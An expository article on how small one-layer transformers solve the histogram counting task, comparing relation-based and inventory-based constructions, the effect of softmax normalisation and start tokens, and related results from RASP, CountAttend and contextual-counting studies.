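# How small transformers count tokens: relation-based and inventory-based solutions to the histogram task

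## The counting task and the models it is studied in

A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes all the symbols in a sequence at once. These symbols, called tokens, can be words, pieces of words, or single characters, and a network's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can handle. Large language models are transformers, and they often fail to count reliably over long sequences. Researchers disagree about why. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) lists explanations based on the network's internal rescaling steps, a shortage of room for representing many different tokens, or the way the network encodes positions.

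One way to study how a transformer computes is to choose a task small enough that a person can write down by hand the weights that solve it, and then check whether training finds similar weights. The histogram task is a common choice for this. The network receives a sequence of L tokens and must output, at every position, how many times the token at that position occurs in the whole sequence. For the sequence A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3, because A occurs once, B three times and D twice.

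The task goes back to *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), which introduced a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer and used histograms as one of its test programs. It has since become a standard task in a benchmark called Transformer Programs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) lists it there with harder tasks such as the double histogram (for each token, how many distinct tokens share its frequency) and frequency ranking (tokens ordered from most to least frequent, so A B D D B B gives B D A).

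### What the task demands

Two things have to happen. Something must establish which positions hold the same token, and something must combine those findings into a number. Weiss and colleagues call the operations "select" and "aggregate". For the example, the comparisons fill a square table, with a 1 wherever the row's token and the column's token match:

| | A | B | D | D | B | B | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
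| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In a sequence with one A, three Bs and two Ds, comparison alone gives each position six yes-or-no facts but no count, and aggregation alone gives every position the same total, six. Small transformers can combine the two steps in either order. In relation-based counting, each position compares its token with every token in the sequence and then adds up the matches. In inventory-based counting, the network first tallies the whole sequence, and then each position picks out the entry for its own token.

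A token's count does not depend on the order of the sequence. Shuffling the sequence to D B A B D B shuffles the counts in the same way, to 2 3 1 3 2 3. Token names do not matter either, so replacing every B with a C leaves the counts unchanged. The answer depends only on which positions hold matching tokens, so a network needs no positional information for this task. Reversing a sequence, another of the test programs that Weiss and colleagues wrote, does require positional information.

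### Two close variants

Some of the theory concerns slightly different tasks. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, study query count, in which the network reports only the frequency of the last token, and most frequent element, in which it reports the highest frequency of any token. On A B D D B B both answers happen to be 3. Rearrange the tokens as A B B B D D and they come apart: query count gives 2, because the last token is now D, while the most frequent element still gives 3. Despite its name, the most-frequent-element task asks for the count and not for the token itself. (Weiss and colleagues have a "Most-Freq" task that does return tokens, sorted by how often they occur.)

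A network that solves the histogram task also solves query count, since the last entry of its output is the answer. Any proof that a class of networks cannot do query count therefore rules out the histogram task for that class too. A proof that the class cannot find the most frequent element does not automatically do the same, because a network that solves the histogram task would still have to find the largest of its L outputs to identify that element.

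### The parts of a transformer

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, called the token's embedding. The network keeps these embeddings in a table with one row for each of the T tokens in its vocabulary. The language model Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an embedding dimension of 8,192 (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). The networks in counting experiments are much smaller.

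Attention moves information between positions. The network multiplies each embedding by learned matrices to obtain a query and a key. The attention score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), and a large score means a good match. Serret compares attention to a database, in which a query returns the value stored under the key that equals it. In attention, each position also has a value vector, and the output at position i blends all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches i's query.

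Most transformers pass each row of scores through the softmax function before using them as multipliers. Softmax replaces a score sⱼ with exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sₖ) over all positions k. The results, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1, so the blend is an average. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, so six equal scores become six weights of 1/6 whether each score was 0 or 100.

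A residual connection then adds the attention step's input to its output, so each position keeps its own embedding with the blend added to it. Next, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Each of its p hidden neurons takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its own weight vector, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A final linear map, the output layer, turns the p neuron activations into the network's answer.

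Shaffy and colleagues distinguish two ways of outputting a count, regression and classification. In regression, the output layer produces a single number, which is rounded to the nearest integer. In classification, it produces a score for every possible count, and the count with the highest score is the answer. Classification places fewer demands on the weights, but it needs a separate output vector for each count, so the output layer grows with the largest count it has to cover. Classification also requires training to cover every count. In the Transformer Programs version of the task, according to *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, the sampled training labels may stop at six, although an input with seven equal values requires the answer seven.

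### The one-layer model and its six versions

Most of what follows concerns a model from Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, three researchers at EPFL in Lausanne. They described it first in a preprint, *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), and then in the paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Counting in Small Transformers* (2025). Write xᵢ for the embedding of the token at position i, as a row vector of length d. The attention step produces

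x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the sum runs over all positions j and Aᵢⱼ is the number by which position i multiplies the embedding at position j. The vector x′ᵢ is the mixed token: the position's own embedding, kept by the residual connection, plus a weighted sum of everything in the sequence. The feed-forward layer and the output layer then compute

scores = ReLU(x′ᵢ W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

and the predicted count is the one with the highest score (the "argmax"). W₁ has d rows and p columns, one column for each hidden neuron. W₂ has p rows and one column for each possible count. The biases b₁ and b₂ are vectors of matching length. All communication between positions goes through the L × L table A, and whatever comparison A does not carry out is left to the p neurons.

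The six versions of the model differ only in where A comes from. There are three sources, each with and without softmax:

| Version | Source of A | Does A depend on the tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| lin | A learned table of L × L numbers, identical for every input | No |
| lin with softmax | The same kind of table, with softmax applied to each row | No |
| dot | Dot product of the query at i and the key at j | Yes |
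| dot with softmax | The same scores, with softmax applied to each row | Yes |
| bos | As dot, with a start token placed before the sequence | Yes |
| bos with softmax | The same scores including the start token, with softmax applied to each row | Yes |

In lin, position 2 multiplies the token at position 5 by the same number in every sequence, so this stage can add tokens up but cannot compare them. In dot, the multiplier can be large when the two tokens match and small when they differ, so A can come close to the table of ones and zeros above. The start token (BOS, for "beginning of sequence") is a special symbol with no content, and it adds one extra term to the sum in every mixed token. This term matters under softmax because it lets some of the weight go to a token with no content.

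The model has one layer with one attention head, meaning one set of queries and keys, whereas language models stack many layers and run many heads in parallel. It uses the embeddings directly as values, without a learned value matrix. It has no residual connection around the feed-forward layer, so the output layer receives only the p neuron activations. It also omits layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard mean and variance. Shaffy and colleagues single out this omission, and their analysis suggests that it matters, because normalisation changes how large the weights must be for a linear read-out to recover a count.

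Every sequence has the same length L. The lin versions need this because their table has a fixed size, and under softmax a known length means that an evenly spread average is the sum divided by a known constant. The model also has no positional embeddings, the vectors most transformers use to mark each token's position. In the dot and bos versions, this builds the task's symmetry into the network, so two positions with the same token get the same mixed token and therefore the same answer. It also makes the task equivalent to query count for these versions, because a network that treats all positions alike and gets the last one right on every sequence must get the others right as well. The lin table can treat positions differently, so the lin versions have to learn the symmetry in training.

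The missing causal mask is the simplification that most separates this model from a chatbot. GPT-type networks generate text from left to right, and a mask prevents each position from using later ones. With a mask, one attention layer could at best compute the running count 1 1 1 2 2 3 for A B D D B B, which matches the histogram only at the last occurrence of each token. The histogram task as given here therefore calls for an encoder transformer, the type Weiss and colleagues also had in mind. A mask would not affect query count, because nothing comes after the last token.

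### Orthogonal embeddings and projection

A mixed token is a sum of embeddings, and the network can count from it only if the sum still shows how much of each token went in. Whether it does depends on the geometry of the embeddings. Two vectors are orthogonal, at right angles, when their dot product is zero. Suppose all T embeddings are orthogonal to one another, write e(t) for the embedding of token t, and take any sum s = Σₜ cₜ e(t) with unknown coefficients cₜ. The dot product of s with e(B) is

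s · e(B) = Σₜ cₜ e(t) · e(B) = c_B ‖e(B)‖²

because every term except the one for B vanishes. Dividing by the squared length of e(B) gives back c_B exactly. This operation is a projection onto e(B), and a hidden neuron is well suited to it, since taking a dot product with a fixed vector is the first thing a neuron does.

The simplest orthogonal embeddings are the coordinate axes. With a vocabulary of A, B, C and D and d = 4, let e(A) = (1, 0, 0, 0), e(B) = (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The embeddings of A B D D B B then sum to (1, 3, 0, 2), which is the count of each token. Yehudai and colleagues build on this sum and call the result the "Histogram solution", which is one method of counting and is easy to confuse with the histogram task. In the model of Behrens and colleagues, the residual connection adds the embedding of the position's own token to the weighted sum. If every Aᵢⱼ equals 0.1, the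 mixed token at position 2 is (0.1, 1.3, 0, 0.2). The entry above 1 belongs to the position's own token, B, and the extra 0.3 comes from three occurrences of B at 0.1 each.

Orthogonal embeddings require d to be at least T, because a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Exact recovery needs only linearly independent embeddings, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but the space can hold at most d of those too. Shaffy and colleagues use linearly independent embeddings in their exact construction, which fits three symbols in three dimensions. Orthogonal embeddings are more convenient because the vector that reads out a token is the token's own embedding.

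When T exceeds d, the projections include interference from other tokens. For example, three tokens A, B and D can be embedded in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −1/2. The sum for A B D D B B is e(A) + 3e(B) + 2e(D), and projecting it onto e(B) gives 3 − 1/2 − 1 = 1.5, while the true coefficient is 3. The error depends on which other tokens are present, so no fixed correction removes it.

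Many more vectors can be nearly orthogonal to one another in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. *Representational Capacity* (2026), an analysis of the geometry of language models, treats the embedding table as a compression of T exactly orthogonal "one-hot" vectors (a single 1, zeros elsewhere) into d dimensions. At random initialisation, the compressed vectors are still nearly orthogonal with high probability. Llama 3 70B has about sixteen tokens per embedding dimension, so its embeddings can at best all be nearly orthogonal.

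## Softmax normalisation and the start token

Relation-based counting depends on a direction that all token embeddings share. Suppose every embedding has a component of 1 along some direction u, and attention multiplies matching tokens by a and all other tokens by b. For a token that occurs k times in a sequence of length L, the mixed token has a component of 1 + ka + (L − k)b along u, where the leading 1 comes from the residual connection. Each extra occurrence changes this component by a − b, so one hidden neuron that reads u can recover the count. The dot and bos versions can both count this way when they use raw scores as multipliers. Softmax interferes with this because it forces the multipliers in each row to add up to 1.

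### Why softmax erases the shared direction

Take the sequence A B D D B B again, and let matching tokens score 1 and different tokens score 0. For a token with count k, softmax gives each match a weight of e/(ke + L − k) and every other token a weight of 1/(ke + L − k), where e ≈ 2.718 is Euler's number. With L = 6 the weights are:

| Token | Count | Weight on each match | Weight on each other token | Matches together | Whole row |
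|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.352 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.288 | 0.106 | 0.576 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.731 | 1 |

Every token has the same component along u, so the blend's component along u equals the row total, which is always 1. Adding the residual connection makes it 2 for A, B and D alike. Behrens and colleagues argue from symmetry that a counting direction would have to be present in every token, because the task treats all tokens alike, and that softmax gives anything present in every token a total weight of 1.

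With softmax and no start token, a single neuron (p = 1) cannot count exactly even if the tokens have unequal components. Call the smallest component m and the largest M. A mixed token's component is one token's component plus an average of components, so it lies between 2m and 2M. A sequence of L copies of the token with the smallest component gives exactly 2m, and L copies of the token with the largest gives exactly 2M. The right answer to both is L. Each output score is a straight-line function of the neuron's activation, so the inputs for which a given count has the highest score form one unbroken interval. A network that gets both sequences right must therefore answer L for everything between 2m and 2M, which covers every possible sequence.

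The training results of Behrens and colleagues agree. With T = 32 and L = 10, dot with softmax came close to perfect accuracy only when d and p had both reached the size of the vocabulary. Attention in these networks still gave larger weights to matching tokens, so the comparison step still worked. The weights also still carry the count, since the "matches together" column of the table rises from 0.352 to 0.731. But that number scales the embedding of the position's own token, so the network has to read it along a different direction for each of A, B and D. This takes a neuron for each token in the vocabulary, which is inventory-based counting.

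### Doubling the sequence

Yehudai and colleagues give an argument that covers feed-forward layers of any width. It compares what a softmax attention layer with no positional information does with a sequence and with the same sequence written twice in a row. When A B D D B B becomes A B D D B B A B D D B B, every token has twice as many copies and each copy gets half the weight. The weighted average at each B is unchanged, and so is everything the network computes from it, although the correct count for B rises from 3 to 6.

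Adding layers does not solve the problem for an encoder. Positions with the same token have identical vectors after the first layer, so the second layer again receives a doubled sequence. The problem is specific to absolute counts. The share of B is one half in both sequences, and Yehudai and colleagues point out that an average is well suited to computing shares.

A fixed sequence length hides the problem, because a network built for L = 6 never receives the doubled version, and a share multiplied by a known length is a count. The solution that Behrens and colleagues construct for dot with softmax, with one neuron per vocabulary token, makes the dependence explicit. If g is the total weight on the matches, the count is

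k = Lg / (e − (e − 1)g)

With L = 6 and g = 0.731 this gives 3. For the twelve-token sequence g is also 0.731, and because the value of L is built into the output layer, the same weights again produce 3 where the answer should be 6. Building in L does not help a network with a single hidden neuron, however, since the interval argument above already works at one fixed length.

### How a start token restores the count

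Both obstacles disappear if the sequence contains a token that occurs a known number of times and is not counted, such as a start token, which occurs exactly once. In Behrens and colleagues' construction for bos with softmax, the ordinary tokens have orthogonal embeddings of length 1, and the start token's embedding is the sum of all T of them. Its dot product with any ordinary token's embedding is therefore 1, the same as for two matching tokens.

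For a token with count k, the row now has L + 1 entries: the start token with score 1, the k matches with score 1, and the L − k other tokens with score 0. After exponentiation the first two groups contribute (k + 1)e to the denominator and the last contributes L − k. The weight on the start token is

w = e / ((k + 1)e + L − k)

In the running example, w is 0.260 for A, 0.224 for D and 0.196 for B. The start token and the matches share a fixed total weight, so the start token gets less when there are more matches.

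One neuron is enough to recover the count if its weight vector is the start token's embedding. Along that direction, the start token has a component of T and each ordinary token a component of 1. The start token, with attention weight w, contributes wT to the mixed token, the ordinary tokens together contribute 1 − w, and the residual connection contributes 1. A bias of −1 cancels the residual contribution, which leaves w(T − 1) + 1. With a vocabulary of four letters, the neuron's activation is 1.781 for count 1, 1.671 for count 2 and 1.588 for count 3. The ordinary tokens' combined contribution is still uninformative, but the activation varies with the count k because the start token's component differs from theirs and its share w depends on k.

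The start token's weight falls with the count if matching tokens score higher than different ones, and rises if they score lower. A network could use either relationship equally well.

Doubling the sequence now changes the result, because the doubled sequence still has only one start token. But the weight w depends on L as well as on k. A token that occurs once in a twelve-token sequence gets w = 0.165, which in a six-token sequence would fall between the values for counts 4 and 5. With these scores, a network still needs the length to determine the count.

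Sharper softmax removes that dependence. Multiply all scores by a factor κ, which the network can do by scaling its query matrix, and the weight becomes e^κ / ((k + 1)e^κ + L − k). As κ grows, the L − k tokens that do not match drop out of the denominator and the weight tends to 1/(k + 1). At κ = 10 the example gives 0.500, 0.333 and 0.250, and the twelve-token sequence gives the same values for the same counts. (Sharpening also suppresses the interference between embeddings that are not orthogonal, which matters when T exceeds d.)

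### The histogram program in RASP

The same fraction, 1/(k + 1), appears in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), the programming language of Weiss and colleagues. Its "aggregate" operation averages over the selected positions, as softmax attention does, so a RASP program cannot add up matches directly. The histogram program selects all positions with the same token, then applies selector_width, which returns the number of positions selected. RASP builds selector_width itself from averages.

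The program starts from a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. Each position selects its matches and position 0, then averages the sequence over the selected positions. If the start token is at position 0, a B in the example selects the start token and three Bs, and the average of 1, 0, 0 and 0 is 1/4. The program takes the reciprocal, 4, and subtracts 1 for the start token, which gives 3.

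Without a start token, position 0 holds an ordinary token, which may or may not match the token being counted. Subtracting 1 then gives the number of matches outside position 0, so the program uses a second selector to check position 0. This selector selects position 0 only if the token there matches, and it returns 1 or 0, which the program adds to the subtotal. In A B D D B B, the A selects only itself in the first step, for an average of 1 and a subtotal of 1 − 1 = 0, and the second selector adds 1. Each B gets 3 from the first step and 0 from the second. Each selector becomes an attention head when RASP translates the program into a transformer layout, so the histogram takes one head with a start token and two without. The version without a start token also needs positional information to identify position 0.

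Weiss and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers of these sizes on sequences of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 26. With a start token, the best one-head network reached 100% test accuracy. Its attention pattern resembled the one in the program, with each position attending to its matches and to the start token, although training did not supervise the attention. Without a start token, the best two-head network reached 99.97%. Cutting the two heads to one lowered the average accuracy from 99.9% to 91.9%.

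That drop is limited evidence that a second head is necessary. A RASP program shows that a certain number of heads is enough, but another solution may need fewer. These networks also had 256-dimensional embeddings and 512 hidden neurons for only 26 letters. That is ample room for inventory-based counting, which may be how a single head still got most answers right. Behrens and colleagues construct exact one-head solutions without a start token, although these either omit softmax or require a fixed sequence length and at least T neurons.

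Attention heads in the language model BERT often focus on separator tokens, and other researchers had guessed that this is how a head does nothing. Based on the program, Weiss and colleagues suggest that a separator could also serve as the neutral position that lets a head measure how many other positions it has selected.

### CountAttend and the cost of inverting 1/k

A network can do without a start token if it can single out one position in another way. Yehudai and colleagues do this for query count, the variant in which only the last token's count matters, with a construction they call CountAttend. The last position attends to the whole sequence, with high scores for tokens identical to its own. If the softmax is sharp enough, each of the k matches gets a weight of about 1/k. These weights add up to about 1 for any k, so their sum doesn't reveal the count. The construction therefore uses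 a positional embedding to mark the last token with a 1 in a reserved coordinate, which is 0 at every other position. After attention, this coordinate holds the weight that the last token gives to itself, which is about 1/k.

The softmax must be sharper for longer sequences. If J is the largest dot product between the unit-length embeddings of two different tokens, the construction needs κ to be at least log(2L)/(1 − J), where L is the sequence length. For orthogonal embeddings, this is about 5.3 at L = 100 and 9.9 at L = 10,000. The scores only have to grow with the logarithm of the length, but Yehudai and colleagues expect even this to cause problems with optimisation and numerical precision.

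The last position's tag is useful only to the last position. In the histogram task, each position would need its own distinguishing mark, whereas a single start token is a reference for all positions.

The feed-forward layer still has to turn 1/k into k. The construction uses four ReLU neurons for each possible count, or 4L in total. Each group of four outputs k when the input lies between 1/(k + ½) and 1/(k − ½) and 0 otherwise, apart from a narrow ramp at each edge. Yehudai and colleagues also state that any ReLU layer that inverts 1/k precisely enough to tell the counts apart needs a width at least proportional to L.

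The proof by Yehudai and colleagues has a gap. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output is a chain of straight segments, with at most one bend per neuron. They require the output at 1/k to lie within one half of k, so that rounding gives the right count, and claim that the chain must then bend somewhere between 1/k and 1/(k − 3) for every k. But the single straight line 181.55 − 8200x stays within one half of k at x = 1/k for all nineteen counts from k = 82 to k = 100. In general, one segment can cover about 2√k counts near k, so a network whose output is rounded needs about √L segments, or roughly ten for L = 100. Width proportional to L is necessary if the raw output has to equal every count exactly, because no three of the points (1/k, k) lie on a straight line. Either way, a layer of fixed width cannot invert 1/k for arbitrarily long sequences, as they conclude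 from their bound.

This is compatible with the start-token construction, in which one hidden neuron is enough for any L, because Yehudai and colleagues use regression and Behrens and colleagues use classification. In classification, each count's score can be a different straight-line function of the same neuron's activation. The argmax switches from one line to the next as the activation changes, so the bends are in the output layer.

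For counts 1 to 3 in the example, three suitable scores are −w, −2w + 0.242 and −3w + 0.452. The constants make neighbouring lines cross halfway between the values of w that the two counts produce:

| True count | w | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | **−0.26** | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.224 | −0.22 | **−0.21** | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.196 | −0.20 | −0.15 | **−0.14** |

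The correct count has the highest score in each row. The same method would read CountAttend's 1/k from one neuron. The number of parameters still grows with L, but in the output layer instead of the hidden layer.

### How quickly the gap closes

Neither kind of output avoids the crowding of the values themselves. The gap between 1/k and 1/(k + 1) is 1/(k(k + 1)), which shrinks with the square of the count:

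| k | 1/k | 1/(k + 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3333 | 0.25 | 0.0833 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

An error of 0.001 in an attention weight doesn't change a count of 10, but at a count of 100 it can produce any answer from about 91 to 111. A network with a single output has to magnify differences in the weight by a factor of 10,100 to separate 100 from 101. In the classification version, the boundary between the two scores has to fall inside a gap of 0.0001 in the weight. Softmax causes this problem by putting the weights for large counts close together, whereas with raw scores as multipliers the step from one count to the next is the same size at every count. The one-neuron construction avoids the problem only in theory, since Behrens and colleagues assume that the network computes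 with infinite precision.

Sharpness makes a large difference when counts are small. With L = 100 and the unsharpened scores of 1 and 0, the start token's weight is 0.0260 for count 1 and 0.0256 for count 2. The gap is only about 0.0004 because the 98 or 99 non-matching tokens take up most of the total weight. In the sharp limit, the two weights are 1/2 and 1/3.

### Contextual counting

Trained networks that lack a start token sometimes learn a substitute. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained networks to count the ones in each of several regions, marked off by square brackets, in a sequence of zeros and ones. Each training sequence had 512 tokens and four regions. The encoder and decoder each had one block with one attention head. The decoder received the region labels 0 to 3 as its prompt and attended to the encoder's output.

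The best networks with causal masking came close to 100% accuracy, and networks without it did very badly. Masking matters because region membership depends on order. With a mask, each 1 can attend to the brackets before it, and the share of opening brackets among them identifies the region: all of them in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third, 4/7 in the fourth, and exactly half anywhere between regions. Without a mask or positional information, every 1 attends to the same set of brackets. Golkar and colleagues prove that such a network cannot solve the task if its output also ignores order, as the decoder's attention does. The histogram task does not depend on order, so masking does not have this benefit there, but the counting step faces the same softmax problem.

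In the most accurate network, which had a start token and no positional encoding, the decoder attended only to the start token and to the ones in the relevant region. The output was a weighted sum of two sets of scores over the possible counts, one from the ones and one from the start token. More ones gave the first set more weight and moved the peak to a higher count. If the decoder had attended only to the ones, their weights would have summed to 1 and the output would not have depended on the count. The peak also became broader as the count grew, as one would expect, because the weights for neighbouring counts became closer together.

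The most accurate network without positional encoding or a start token used the closing brackets instead. Training sequences always contained four of them, so together they served as a constant. This network still worked on sequences of 300 tokens but failed on sequences with three regions. Other networks used the zeros, which make up about half of the sequence. They worked on sequences with three regions but failed when the length changed. All of these networks performed well on the training distribution, and only tests on changed inputs showed which constant each one relied on.

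Golkar and colleagues trained only three networks per configuration, so their results give little evidence of how often each solution arises. The results do show that a network given a start token may not use it. When the decoder also had a feed-forward layer, the best network ignored the start token and relied on the closing brackets.

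## Inventory-based counting: one feed-forward neuron per token

In inventory-based counting, attention adds up the embeddings of the whole sequence. With orthogonal embeddings, the sum keeps a separate component for each token. The feed-forward layer has one hidden neuron for each of the T tokens in the vocabulary. At any position, only the neuron for that position's token is active, and its activation gives the count. Softmax cannot erase the count because this method does not rely on a direction that all tokens share.

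Behrens and colleagues describe the feed-forward layer as an inventory, or look-up table, that memorises the alphabet. Its weights store a list of token directions. They can't store the counts, because they stay fixed while the counts change from sequence to sequence. The counts are in the mixed token, and each neuron reads one of them.

### The construction for fixed mixing

The simplest case is the lin version, in which attention cannot compare tokens at all. Behrens and colleagues set every entry of the L × L mixing table to 1/L, use orthogonal embeddings of length 1, make the columns of W₁ equal to the T embeddings, and give every neuron a bias of −1. Write k_t for the number of times token t occurs. At a position that holds token s, the mixed token is

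x′ = e(s) + (1/L) Σₜ k_t e(t)

The neuron for token t takes the dot product of this vector with e(t) and adds the bias. Orthogonality removes every other term, which leaves

z_t = k_t/L + [t = s] − 1

where [t = s] is 1 if t is the position's own token and 0 otherwise. For the position's own token, the 1 from the residual connection cancels the bias, and the neuron has the value k_s/L. For any other token the value is k_t/L − 1. This is always negative, because at least one of the L positions holds s and so k_t is at most L − 1. ReLU then sets it to zero.

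For A B D D B B and a vocabulary of A, B, C and D, the values before ReLU are:

| Position's token | A neuron | B neuron | C neuron | D neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1/6** | −3/6 | −1 | −4/6 |
| B | −5/6 | **3/6** | −1 | −4/6 |
| D | −5/6 | −3/6 | −1 | **2/6** |

Each row of the table has one positive entry, and multiplying it by 6 gives the count. ReLU keeps this entry and sets the negative ones to zero. Without ReLU, each row would add up to −2, and an output layer that weights all neurons equally could not distinguish the three tokens.

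All the neurons can share the same output weights because only one is active after the ReLU. Its activation γ is k/L for a token with count k. The score for each possible count c can be cγ − c²/(2L), which equals (k² − (c − k)²)/(2L) and is therefore largest when c = k. At a B, γ is 0.5 and the scores for counts 1 to 6 are 0.42, 0.67, 0.75, 0.67, 0.42 and 0, so the network answers 3. Behrens and colleagues use different linear functions of γ as scores, but their lines for neighbouring counts also cross halfway between the two activations.

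The mixing weight has to be small. Suppose it were 0.3 instead of 1/6 and the sequence were A B B B B B. At the A, the B neuron would reach 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 and fire alongside the A neuron, whose activation is 0.3. The output layer would receive 0.8 instead of 0.3, so it could not recover A's count of one. A weight of at most 1/(L − 1) prevents this for every sequence.

The list must also be complete. If a fifth token E appeared, with an embedding orthogonal to the other four, no neuron would respond to it, and the scores above would give a count of 1 however often E occurred.

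This construction works for any L above 2 as long as d and p are both at least T. It shows that T neurons are enough, but does not by itself show that a network with fewer must fail. Trained networks with fixed mixing behave much like the construction, although their weights do not match it exactly.

Behrens and colleagues call the method less parameter-efficient than relation-based counting, which is true of the feed-forward and output layers but not always of the whole network. With T = d = 32 and L = 10, inventory-based counting needs 1,386 parameters in those layers (32 × 32 + 32 in the hidden layer and 32 × 10 + 10 in the output layer), while a one-neuron network needs 53. But the lin table has only 100 entries, while the query and key matrices of a dot network have 2,048 between them. Including 1,024 embedding parameters in each case, the totals are 2,510 for lin with 32 neurons and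 3,125 for dot with one. The lin table grows with L², so its advantage disappears for longer sequences.

### What the residual connection contributes

Uniform mixing gives every position the same average, which is (1/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6) in the example. A feed-forward layer that received only this vector would give the same answer at all six positions, although the correct answers are 1, 3 and 2. The residual connection adds the position's own embedding, which marks the entry to read. Without it, this construction fails on every sequence whose tokens have unequal counts.

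The network needs such a mark, but attention could supply it instead of the residual connection. For example, a fixed table of attention weights can put half of each position's weight on itself and spread the other half evenly over the sequence. The entry for the position's own token is then 1/2 + k/(2L) and no other entry exceeds 1/2, so a bias of −1/2 separates them. These weights add up to 1, so they are possible with softmax too.

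Dot-product attention can mark the token being counted by giving more weight to the positions that hold it. With softmax, orthogonal embeddings and a sharpness κ such that e^κ > L − 1, these matching positions receive more than half of the total weight, so every other token receives less than half. With κ = 2 in the example, the matching positions' share is 0.596 for A, 0.787 for D and 0.881 for B, and a bias of −1/2 again silences the neurons for the other tokens. The residual connection is therefore necessary when all the mixing weights are equal but optional when they can differ.

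### The versions with softmax

Uniform mixing uses L weights of 1/L in each row, which already sum to 1. Softmax produces these weights when all scores in the table are equal, so lin with softmax can compute the same function as lin. Normalisation prevents counting along a shared direction, but it does not interfere with counting here, because the count of each token lies along its own direction and only the total over all tokens is constant.

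Dot with softmax can imitate this too. If the query matrix is zero, every score is zero and every weight is 1/L. Behrens and colleagues prove their result for a different choice, in which attention does compare tokens, with the same scores of 1 and 0 as in the earlier softmax example. If the feed-forward weights and the bias of −1 stay as they were, the neuron for the position's own token gives the total weight on the matches,

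g = ke/(ke + L − k)

and the neuron for any other token t has the value k_t/(ke + L − k) − 1, which is negative. At a B in the example, the B neuron gives 0.731, while the A, C and D neurons have −0.910, −1 and −0.821 before ReLU.

The model still needs the residual connection and the bias to select the right token, because the comparison in attention is not enough. At the A, the single match has a weight of 0.352 and the three Bs together have 0.389, so the blend contains more of B than of A.

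Multiplying out the denominator and collecting the terms in k gives gL = k(e − (e − 1)g), which rearranges to the earlier formula k = Lg/(e − (e − 1)g). The output layer doesn't need to carry out this division, which it couldn't do because it is linear. For a fixed L, g takes only L different values, and one straight line in g for each count is enough to tell them apart.

Those values are unevenly spaced, unlike the ones from uniform mixing:

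| Count | Activation, uniform mixing | Activation, dot with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.931 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The margin, which is the gap between the activations for neighbouring counts, is always 1/L under uniform mixing. With softmax attention it shrinks from 0.224 between counts 1 and 2 to 0.069 between counts 5 and 6. For long sequences it falls from about e/L at the lowest counts to about 1/(eL) at the highest. Softmax attention therefore makes low counts easier to tell apart than uniform mixing does, and high counts harder.

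Sharpening the softmax makes this worse, although it helped the network with a start token. With κ = 10, the matches take almost all the weight whether there are one or two of them, so the gap between counts 1 and 2 falls to 0.00014. Without a start token, the matches share the weight only with the other tokens, so their total weight depends on the count only if the other tokens keep some of it.

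### The Histogram solution

Yehudai and colleagues arrived at nearly the same network for query count. Their Histogram solution uses two attention heads. One has a query matrix of zero, so it averages the one-hot embeddings of the tokens up to and including the current one. At the last position, this gives a vector u₁ with entries k_t/L. The other head scores matches so strongly that it returns the last token's own embedding, u₂. The feed-forward neuron for token t then computes

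ReLU(L u₁[t] − H(1 − u₂[t]))

where H is a large constant. If t is the last token, the second term vanishes and the neuron gives k_t. Otherwise the neuron subtracts H and is silent. For A B D D B B, the B neuron gives 3 and the others give 0.

Setting H = L turns the expression into L × ReLU(k_t/L + [t = s] − 1), which is the neuron Behrens and colleagues use, multiplied by L.

The two designs need different numbers of dimensions. Yehudai and colleagues keep u₁ and u₂ in separate coordinates, so their theorem requires d > 2T. They note that one head is enough if half of the coordinates hold the result of attention and the other half pass the original token through the residual connection. But the neuron only uses a sum of the two entries, so the entries can share one set of coordinates, and T dimensions are enough.

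The embeddings do not have to be one-hot either. For other orthogonal embeddings, Yehudai and colleagues suggest rotating the vectors back to the coordinate axes before applying ReLU. Setting the columns of W₁ to the embeddings does this rotation without an extra step.

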